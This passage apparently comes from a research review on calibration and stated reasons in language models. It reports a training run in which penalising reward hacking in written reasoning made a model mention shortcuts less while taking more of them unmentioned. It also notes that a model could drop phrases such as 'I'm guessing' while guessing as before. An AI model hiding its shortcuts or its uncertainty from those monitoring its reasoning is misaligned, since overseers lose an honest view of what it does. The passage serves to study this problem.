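Training to rate confidence helped somewhat on all three subjects, though on misconceptions the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18. Training to compare questions did not help the model rate its answers, and training to rate did not reliably help it compare. Training on both gave GPT-4.1-mini and Llama their best ratings but made Llama worse at comparing.

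Wu and colleagues found wider transfer in one respect. After training only on mathematics, their 4-billion-parameter model had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is easier than it sounds, because a model that gets most questions wrong can be well calibrated by always stating low confidence.

The failure to transfer between rating and comparing matters more for stated reasons. In both tasks, a model judges how likely it is to be right, yet training on one didn't improve the other. Naming a source or describing what it remembers differs even more from stating a number, so developers who want informative reasons will probably have to train and test them directly.

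### Penalising what a model writes

Developers might also try to suppress bad reasons by penalising them, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

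Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model, so the results do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

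Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose in proportion to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were about 1,260 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning grew from 112 to about 459. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty itself probably taught the model to leave them out.

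The run did not test recalled facts, but a reward for good reasons could create the same pressure. If raters mark down "I'm guessing" or "I can't name a source for this", a model can avoid the penalty by dropping the phrase and guessing as before. Band and colleagues' method, which scores readers' forecasts, also puts pressure on wording, but it discourages hiding doubt because the reward falls when the text makes a reader too sure of a wrong answer.
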